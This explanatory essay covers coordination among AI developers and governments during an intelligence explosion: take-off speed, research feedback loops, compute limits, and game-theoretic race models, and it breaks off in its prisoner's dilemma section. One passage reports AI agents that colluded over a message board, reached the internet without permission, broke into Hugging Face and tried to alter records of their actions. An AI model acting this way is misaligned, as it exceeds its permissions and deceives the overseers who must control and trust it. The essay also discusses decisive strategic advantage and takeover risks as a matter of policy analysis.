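# Coordination during an intelligence explosion: could developers and governments cooperate, and what if the take-off is local?

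## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would have to be coordinated?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence that happens because AI systems are doing the AI research. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), who imagined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yet the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

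The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's reasoning as a chain of premises. There will be AI as intelligent as people, soon followed by AI more intelligent than any person, and soon after that by AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers added "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to build more intelligent ones, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He thought that nothing internal to AI could rule out the possibility that people might decide the research is a bad idea and stop it, which seems right, since that depends on people. In these terms, coordination is an attempt by people in rival companies and rival states to produce a defeater on purpose, or at least a partial one that makes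 the explosion slower or better supervised.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. This newer definition doesn't require a machine like Good's, which outdoes everybody at everything. It is about the rate of progress, so it covers both one system rewriting itself and a million copies of a system working on its successor. The 22 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are direct competitors. They admit that it is tricky to say precisely when an explosion has begun, and any agreement triggered by the start of one would face the same difficulty.

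### The loop

AI systems that are good at AI research add to the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that add to it again. The new workers can be more numerous, faster or more able. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models which count only how cheaply AI workers run describe an explosion of labour, and that growth in the workers' intelligence would add to that explosion.

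Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that AI running on OpenAI's hardware alone could do about 20 million researcher-days of work every day. The leading companies employ a few thousand human researchers. The estimate starts from the roughly ten trillion tokens, the small units of text that AI models produce, that OpenAI's hardware can generate each day. It divides that by the 500,000 or so tokens a model used in one set of research tests on a task lasting up to eight hours. The result could be off by a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. It also assumes that AI of expert ability costs about as much to run as today's systems, which may turn out to be false. Even 20 million AI researchers would do less work than that number implies, because they would need the same scarce hardware for their experiments.

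Discussion often focuses on a *software-driven* intelligence explosion, one that better algorithms, data and code produce without more or better chips, because software improvements can take effect quickly. A better algorithm, training dataset or way of organising the research can go into the next AI system almost at once, and that system can start work on its successor. A better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so Chan and colleagues expect that research automation could go a long way before anyone outside saw it. They judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

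### Take-off, and who ends up on top

*Take-off* is the period between AI with roughly human-level research ability and AI far beyond it. In a *local* take-off, one developer or country pulls far ahead of all the others, while in a *broad* one many advance more or less together. The economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that a local take-off will happen, describes its classic form as a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finding one big innovation in AI software and racing ahead of the world (reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). A local take-off can also be less extreme, since the leader might already be one of the richest companies on earth or a superpower.

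The speed of a take-off is distinct from how widely it spreads across developers, but can affect it. Suppose a follower reaches each capability three months after the leader. If progress becomes ten times faster and the lag stays the same, the follower will be behind by what would be two and a half years of progress at today's pace. This is why Ord thinks self-improving AI makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A large part of the dispute over local take-off is whether the lag would stay at three months.

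The speed of a take-off itself affects the chances of agreement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a long argument between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, describes a trade-off. A fast take-off gives little warning. A slow one leaves time to test weaker systems and involve governments, but the result then depends on ordinary, messy political and economic competition that no one can steer.

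At the extreme, a local take-off could give one actor what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that such an advantage depends on what rivals have, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be of little use now. In the online discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States had such an advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs and could have struck Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had any. Another answered that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would probably have survived a few bombs too. Grace replied that even if the United States could have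 dominated the world, no small group inside it could easily have done so. The same distinction applies to AI, because a company with a huge lead would still be inside a state with police and an army.

In the same discussion, Christiano thought that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could in principle end up with 90% if the value of its holdings changed abruptly and nobody had foreseen it, though he did not think this very likely. Without such abrupt changes, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

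A holder of a decisive strategic advantage could end rivalry altogether. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses *singleton* to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI would all count. Even a moral code might count, if its followers favoured one another and could enforce it, so that holdouts had reason to join. All of these would be able to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

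An agreement about AI could be much narrower than a singleton, since it need only bind the parties on one technology. But a singleton could still take the place of an agreement, because if rivals do not coordinate voluntarily, the winner of a local take-off may coordinate them without their consent. Bostrom makes a version of this point when he writes that a singleton created beforehand might spread the benefits more fairly than one that grew out of one party's technological lead.

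### Who would agree with whom, and on what

Developers and governments could coordinate in several ways. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, could agree among themselves. A government could make rules for the developers in its own country. Governments could also make agreements with each other, above all the United States and China. These arrangements depend on one another, because a pact among American companies does not restrain Chinese ones, and a government that cannot see what its own companies are doing can promise little to another government.

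As for what they would agree on, the proposals fall under four heads:

- Pace. Ord mentions speed limits on how much capability may rise per month, enforced pauses when systems reach certain levels, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement.
- Safety standards. A developer might have to show that it monitors its automated research well before it expands it. Chan and colleagues also suggest that some tests should take place on networks with no connection to the outside.
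- Sharing. At the modest end this means telling each other about incidents and early warning signs. At the ambitious end it means access to the research, the systems or the income. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and access to frontier AI open to many parties.
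- Limits on using a lead. Whoever gets ahead would promise not to use its position to dominate the rest, or would agree in advance to share power.

The last of these, a promise not to exploit a lead, burdens only the winner, and only later, whereas a limit on pace burdens every party now. That should make parties more willing to sign the promise but less likely to believe that the winner will keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. Afterwards, the leader may need nothing that the others can offer.

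### Why slow down, and why not

One reason to coordinate is to gain time to find and repair *misaligned* systems, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to spot a fault and lose the expertise to fix it, and a misaligned system that helps to build its successor could pass the fault on. Chan and colleagues cite an episode from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation from each other. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The episode is good evidence that containment fails with present systems, but because people found out, it is much weaker evidence that a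 failure with later systems would be permanent.

Everyone else needs time too. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to settle his response to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. The faster pace is a problem because people and their institutions do not speed up with the technology. If they did, history would run the same course. Remedies can also lag behind threats. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture each vaccine and give it to each patient.

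The third reason is that an intelligence explosion could concentrate power. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival armies restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might strike first. Within a country, a leader who can automate the state's work needs fewer people's cooperation to seize control of the state.

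Delaying an intelligence explosion would also delay its benefits. Chalmers listed a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. With a delay, people could die of diseases that would otherwise have been curable. Despite their worries, MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that a faster course of history would be worse than a slower one. Some of the dangers may also be smaller than they look, because AI could excel at mathematics and hacking long before it excels at everything, slow experiments and supply chains could hold technology back, and AI could speed up safety research as well.

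The other objection is that whoever controls a slowdown could misuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow every company except its favourite. Bostrom has a similar worry about singletons, on a larger scale. A badly run state may lose out to its neighbours or learn from them, but a singleton has no neighbours, so its failure would affect everyone.

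The harm from delay grows with its length, whereas a loss of control or a seizure of power might be impossible to reverse and would also put the later benefits in doubt. This favours a limited slowdown around the most dangerous period over an indefinite halt. The worry about abuse is harder to answer, because a body with enough power to stop a determined developer could also use that power to favour some developers over others. This worry matters at least as much for how to design an agreement as for whether to have one.

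### What "tractable" means

Calling coordination desirable does not make it achievable. An agreement has to pass three tests before it can do any good.

Coordination requires a deal that each party prefers to the race it expects, including the risks. A developer that is confident it will come first and control what it builds will want a lot in return for slowing down, while one that fears losing or fears its own systems will settle for less.

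Each party must also be able to check that the others are complying, and there must be some way to penalize violations. Otherwise, a deal everyone prefers can still fail because each party suspects the others of continuing in secret.

Finally, the parties have to conclude the deal and get it working in time. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and they want preparations ready to use as the evidence comes in. Delay also makes the other tests harder to meet, because a bargain that suits two equal rivals may no longer suit one of them if it pulls ahead.

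An agreement has to pass all three tests, so moderate doubts about each add up. As an invented example, if one had a 50% chance of passing each test, and the chances were independent, it would have a one in eight chance of passing all three. In reality the chances are linked, because better ways of checking make more deals acceptable, and drafting the terms early saves time later.

How likely an agreement is and how much extra effort would raise its chances are separate questions. People deciding where to put their money or careers usually mean the second when they ask whether a problem is tractable. Suppose an agreement has a 5% chance, and a few years of engineering on verification would raise it to 8%. The agreement would still be unlikely, but with stakes this high the engineering could be well worth funding. If the chance were 60% and nobody's work could change it, more people working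 on it wouldn't help. Verification is a plausible place to look for such gains because the work can begin before anyone decides to sign.

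## How fast could it go, and would it stay with one developer or country?

The time available for developers and governments to get an agreement working depends on whether AI progress would keep speeding up once AI systems did the research. In most fields, researchers use up the easy ideas first, so maintaining the same rate of progress takes more and more researchers. AI research is unusual because it could supply its own extra researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI workers. Progress accelerates if this workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

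The *returns to research effort*, written r, measure that balance. If doubling a developer's research effort doubles the efficiency of its software, r is 1. If efficiency quadruples, r is 2. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the acceleration fades.

### From r to a number of months

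In a 2025 post for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with how quickly the software had become more efficient. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 but are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for computer vision and for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, both extend below 1, one as low as 0.4.

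Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research effort. Language models rely on a technique from computer vision, for example, and a count of language papers misses the work that produced it. So Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's computing budget and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. In their central estimates, software efficiency grew at 1.1 a year on a logarithmic scale and the combined research inputs at about 1.15, which puts r just under 1. This method has a similar flaw, because OpenAI also uses ideas from outside the company.

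Chan and colleagues turned the estimates based on papers into a timetable. Let A be the quality of the software and E the amount of research labour. In a standard model from the economics of innovation, A grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra labour helps when many researchers work at once. After full automation, E rises in proportion to A, since better software means more or better AI workers. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r, defined as λ/β, is above 1.

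Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. At these values, each doubling of A makes growth about 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software improvements now double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months. From that pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be a little over ten times as fast as it is today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

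The 17 months begin when AI has taken over all of the research, and the calculation leaves out any shortage of compute or data. The estimate is also less reliable than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone, but the timetable depends on the difference between them. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. Seventeen months could also be too long, because the calculation starts from today's pace, and the arrival of millions of AI researchers would probably speed up progress before any feedback began.

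Ord's August 2026 paper on the same subject also uses the letter r, but for a different quantity. Ord writes dA/dt = kA^r, so his r equals 1 + λ − β in the notation of the model above. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, and with these averages both are near 1.39 because β is so close to 1. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, r would be 1.4 as defined here and 1.2 as Ord defines it.

### What could slow the loop down

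Compute is probably the most serious obstacle, since all the AI researchers would need the same chips for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of the input to research progress. One standard assumption is that extra labour always helps but only partly makes up for missing compute. Under that assumption, holding compute fixed cuts r to a third of its value. Even the highest central estimate, 1.9, would fall to about 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

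The size of the obstacle depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that labour can replace compute fairly well if small experiments are enough, but that more labour helps little without more compute if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues think the question is open, and point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models.

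Even a real bottleneck might leave room for a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula in which compute sets a hard limit, and even unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That is still three times the tenfold pace in the timetable. If the formula gives labour and compute equal weight, reaching ten times today's pace takes roughly 800 times today's labour. Replacing a few thousand people with twenty million AI researchers would be a larger increase than that.

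Data is a bigger problem in some subjects than in others. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. Much of AI research allows similarly quick checks, whereas biology often needs slow experiments on living things. AI could therefore become extremely good at AI research well before it was as good at everything else, which would limit what the leading developer or country could do with its advantage.

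Some tasks may also resist automation. In the study of AI researchers described below, 15 of the 25 interviewees distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad. There is little evidence on how much such tasks would slow progress, though theoretical work by Davidson and others suggests that an intelligence explosion could still happen if software and hardware research were both automated fast enough.

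The remaining obstacle is the time it takes to go once around the loop, from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Ord calls this the *generation time*. In smooth equations like the one above, growth becomes infinite at a definite date if r is greater than 1, because every improvement feeds back at once. Real improvements come in steps. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only so many fit before any given date, and the curve never becomes vertical, however much each step adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord considers this the default if AI can produce explosive growth at all. He finds it plausible that automation would shorten the generation time until it reached a floor. Progress would then continue at a high but steady rate before levelling off.

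This is a problem for the 17-month timetable. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and the timetable's last four doublings take about three months in total. A developer would need to make a single new model sixteen times as efficient as the one before, or find faster ways to improve. It could keep refining an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training would be quicker. Nobody knows how much those methods would help. Ord suggests requiring developers to report their generation times, which seems sensible because those times show how much faster the loop could still become.

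Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that, after full automation, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The nine doublings in the timetable multiply efficiency by only 512, so on this estimate progress would be ten times as fast as it is today long before software reached those limits.

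### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, has published the most specific figures. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms. By August, as Chan and colleagues report, it did 26%. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. These findings are consistent, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster. The big gains come at the end, when little of the work still depends on people.

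Another approach is to measure how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labour or compute. They put the threshold at a 15% gain in AI research productivity for each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for scoring models. Since coding agents came out, the gain has been around 9% per point, and it has been rising.

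That 9% is a rough estimate based on how much AI is reported to speed up engineers. METR (2026), a research organisation that employs two of the nine economists, describes the paper's calibration as very loose and a first draft. In the same informal note, METR reviews the reasons an acceleration might not last and does not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. It seems that no software-driven explosion had begun by September 2026, and that nobody can say with confidence how far off the threshold is.

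AI researchers disagree about whether AI progress could become explosive. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

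Opinion split mostly by workplace. Researchers at the frontier companies tended to see a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to remove. Company researchers said they had seen earlier predictions of obstacles prove false. Sceptics replied that companies which depend on investors have reason to exaggerate, and people at the companies admitted that those who share their view are more likely to join.

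Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some of whom they found through papers on this subject, so people who take the idea seriously are probably overrepresented. The interviews also took place about a year before Anthropic reported its 26%. They are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view today.

### Would one project leave everyone else behind?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could go from unremarkable to far ahead of everyone else in weeks or even hours, leaving outsiders no time to copy it. He compared a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, where a small increase in the number of new fissions per fission turned a reaction that died away into one that kept growing. The threshold at r = 1 is a more precise version of the same idea.

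Hanson expected AI to spread as farming and industry had. Each sped up economic growth enormously, but people copied, bought and stole the new methods, and no one farm or factory took over the world. He thought a capable mind consists mostly of a great many useful pieces of knowledge, which many teams would build and trade, so a project that worked alone would miss out on what the others had learned.

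Christiano also expected a gradual take-off, though one that would still be very fast by historical standards. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, someone will have built a slightly worse one, which people will already be using and competing to improve. A leader would then be only a little ahead of several strong rivals.

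Events since 2008 fit Hanson's and Christiano's views about who builds advanced AI better than Yudkowsky's. Several very large companies have built it with enormous quantities of hardware, and improvements have mostly come one after another. This is strong evidence against the idea that a small team would build it through a secret discovery. It is weaker evidence about what happens after AI takes over the research, which is when Yudkowsky expected the break with the past.

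A gradual take-off could also be local. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, argued this in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. As progress speeds up, a lead of a few months amounts to a larger gap in technology. A company or country that kept such a lead throughout a gradual take-off could therefore end up with weapons and industry that its rivals cannot match, unless knowledge and hardware spread fast enough to shrink the lead.

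### Which kind of explosion, and in whose hands

How far power spreads also depends on what the explosion requires. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three cases: AI improves only software, AI also designs better chips, or AI and robots also build the chip factories.

| | Software alone | Software and chip technology | Full supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
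| What AI automates | All AI research | All AI and chip research | All of that, plus the physical work of making chips |
| Longest wait in the loop | Months, to train a new model | Many months, to put new technology into factories and make the chips | Years, to build new factories |
| Chance that progress accelerates | About 50% | About 75% | About 90% |
| Countries most involved | The United States | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Also China, the Gulf states and many others |
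| Concentration of power | Potentially extreme | Moderate | Lowest |

The percentages are very rough and leave aside regulation and war. They suggest a problem for coordination, because the explosion that Forethought considers least likely to accelerate would, if it happened, come first, be the most sudden, and put power in the fewest hands. The leader would then probably be an American company that already had a large stock of chips, since most AI compute and most frontier developers are in the United States.

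If software alone is not enough, the leader needs other companies and countries. A company can't make advanced chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could ask for something in return. A full supply chain also takes mines, power stations and construction on a huge scale. Forethought expects this to give an advantage to countries that can expand their industry quickly and have permissive regulations, and it thinks this may favour authoritarian states over democracies.

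The types could also follow one another. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after a roughly thousandfold gain in *effective compute*, meaning hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Progress then has to wait for better chips and new factories. Rivals could catch up on software during the slowdown, unless the leader had already used its lead to secure the hardware.

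A country could become dominant through economic growth alone, without conquering anyone, as Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Two economies that grow at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes. But if growth keeps accelerating, the economy that started earlier or larger is always growing faster, and its share of world output can keep rising. Suppose, as an invented example, that two countries follow the same growth path, with one a year ahead. When both double in size every year, the leader is twice as large as the follower. Once both have doubled every month for a year, the leader is 4,096 times as large.

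Real economies trade, copy one another and need land and minerals that others own, which would hold the ratio down. Still, an outcome like this would involve no attack that might provoke a response, and it might be hard to notice until it was far advanced. It would also take much longer than a software explosion in a single company, because factories and power stations have to be built.

### How far behind would a rival be?

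Rival developers are currently close together, and none has yet gained a lasting lead. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. It also counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks.

A four-month lag could represent much more progress during a take-off than it does today, and the gap in progress could grow quickly even if the lag stayed at four months. In the timetable of Chan and colleagues, the leader makes about four and a half doublings in the four months before it reaches ten times today's pace. A rival four months behind would then be some 20 months behind, measured at today's rate of progress. If the leader then ran at the tenfold pace for four months, the same lag would amount to 40 months.

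The four-month lag could grow if developers stopped selling their best models. It is so short partly because competitors can study those models and train cheaper ones on their answers, a practice known as distillation. A developer whose AI did most of its research might prefer to keep that AI to itself. Field and colleagues report that half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected this, and only a fifth expected public release. (Their summary gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use.) The most common reasons were that a public release would speed up competitors and that serving customers takes compute away from research. But companies need income and investors, and holding back a product while competitors sell theirs is expensive.

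Secrecy also has limits, because researchers change jobs, spies steal, and different teams come upon the same idea. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, would immediately have the leader's system, but to keep up it would need enough hardware to run as many copies as the leader. Stolen weights are therefore most useful to another large developer or a state, and theft may close a gap between countries more easily than one between a frontier developer and a small one.

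A rival's compute matters just as much without theft. Suppose a rival reaches full automation four months after the leader, with half the leader's hardware. It can run half as many AI researchers. If progress is proportional to their number, its first nine doublings take 34 months instead of the leader's 17, and its lag grows from four months to 21. With equal hardware, the lag would stay at four months.

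The bottlenecks also help rivals. If scarce compute or long training runs limited the leader to three times today's pace, a rival four months behind would never trail by more than about a year of progress at today's pace. Once the leader's software approaches its limits, the same rival would catch up within four months if it had equal hardware, unless the leader had used those months to stop it.

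## Why might rivals race when all would prefer to slow down?

When developers are only months apart, each has a reason to hurry even if all of them think hurrying is dangerous. A developer that stops to test its systems may come second, and the danger may remain because the winner may have tested even less. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how strong this pressure is and what would relieve it. Its main tool is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. A race can be a Nash equilibrium even when every racer would prefer that they all stop.

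### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with all values between 0 and μ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

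A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ makes capability matter more relative to skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, so when μ is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever the others do.

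How much safety the teams give up depends on what they know. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team could be in this position even if it knows its staff and hardware well, because it may not know how hard the problem is. In this case, all n teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it now wins with a more dangerous system, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

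s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, s is exactly 1, so there is no risk of disaster.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weak ones take more risks. A weak team will probably lose, and the extra danger only matters if it wins. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

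again up to a maximum of 1. With the same numbers as before, that is x/2. The more capable team always wins, and the better of two random draws between 0 and 2 averages 4/3. The winner's safety therefore averages 2/3, which leaves a 33% risk of disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the leader's margin over the second team, written Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team has to push its own safety just below s − Δ. A win would then be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking does not pay as long as se is no larger than Δ. So the most caution the leader can afford is

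s = Δ/e

A larger lead therefore lets a team be more cautious. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.5 can raise its safety level only to 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. If it took more care, its rival would overtake it. With enmity of one half, the same lead lets it be completely safe, because the second team no longer gains anything by taking risks. Two teams with capabilities between 0 and 2 are less than one point apart three times out of four, so at full enmity the leader usually accepts some risk of disaster. The risk averages about 42% across all possible leads.

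The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The direction of the effects carries over to real races, but the percentages are not forecasts. Some of them depend heavily on the model's parameters. For example, the 0% at full enmity becomes 50% if μ is 1 instead of 2. Less enmity always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging projects, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Today's frontier developers can see one another's test results and keep overtaking each other, which puts them uncomfortably close to the case with full information and a small lead.

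### Does it help to know where the others stand?

An agreement requires the parties to learn a good deal about each other, but the table shows that in this model knowledge tends to make the race more dangerous. There are exceptions even within the model. When e is 0.5 and μ is 1, two teams run a 56% risk if each knows only its own capability, and a 42% risk if each knows both teams' capabilities.

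*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes a clearer case for openness. It models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. When the states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close drastically cut safety to win. Overall, public information is usually less risky than private information in the model.

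The disagreement with the 2013 model is probably due to what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of victory. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The race in the 2013 model is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. If a narrow lead only slightly improved the odds, two close rivals would gain little by dropping their last precautions. An intelligence explosion could make a race more decisive, since a lead of a few months might grow to years, and openness would then be riskiest at the time when an agreement most depended on it.

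Secrecy can reduce safety in ways that the 2013 model leaves out. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an earlier version of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, points out that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in performance and too little in safety. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their model contains no agreements, so it cannot show how much this reduces safety.

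The effect of a lead is also less simple than s = Δ/e suggests. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys now despite the risk because that is its only chance of winning, so the danger falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect.

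Helping a cautious leader pull further ahead could backfire if a hostile rival stays close enough to gamble. The lead has to be large enough to discourage the gamble, and it is hard to know beforehand how large that is.

Making the technology safer can backfire too. Suppose a shortcut carries a 30% risk of disaster and neither state is willing to take it. Researchers then halve the risk, and both states decide that 15% is acceptable. The overall risk has risen from zero to at least 15%. Stafford and colleagues find that this added risk-taking can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when rivals are not yet using the riskiest versions of a technology. Making the shortcut safer still helps once rivals are taking it anyway, but safety research alone may not slow a race down.

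### When the racers misjudge the danger or can make a deal

Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, real developers don't know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to give up any of its lead for caution. Suppose that two teams with an enmity of one half both believe the danger is a tenth of its true size. The second team would be willing to drop all its precautions, since it sees a 90% chance of success if it wins and a payoff of at most one half if its rival does. The leader can then stay ahead only by keeping its safety down to Δ, as it would at full enmity. The real risk rises from 23% back to 42%, so the better relations no longer reduce it.

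The teams in the model also choose a safety level once and keep it. In a longer race, a developer might become more careful after a frightening test result, or match a rival's caution for as long as it lasted. It might also discover that its rival had stopped taking precautions. Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements of this sort, including fuzzy information about capabilities and enmity that varies between teams, but leave them out to keep the model simple.

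More importantly, the model does not let the teams bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses something by breaking it. But when being first is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is moderate. Whether a deal is possible depends on what each side would gain by cheating.

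### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Those who argue that a race is unavoidable usually treat it as a *prisoner's dilemma*. Two states can each race or hold back. Both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each would most like to race alone. Racing wins the prize if the other state holds back and avoids defeat if it races. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if they had held back.

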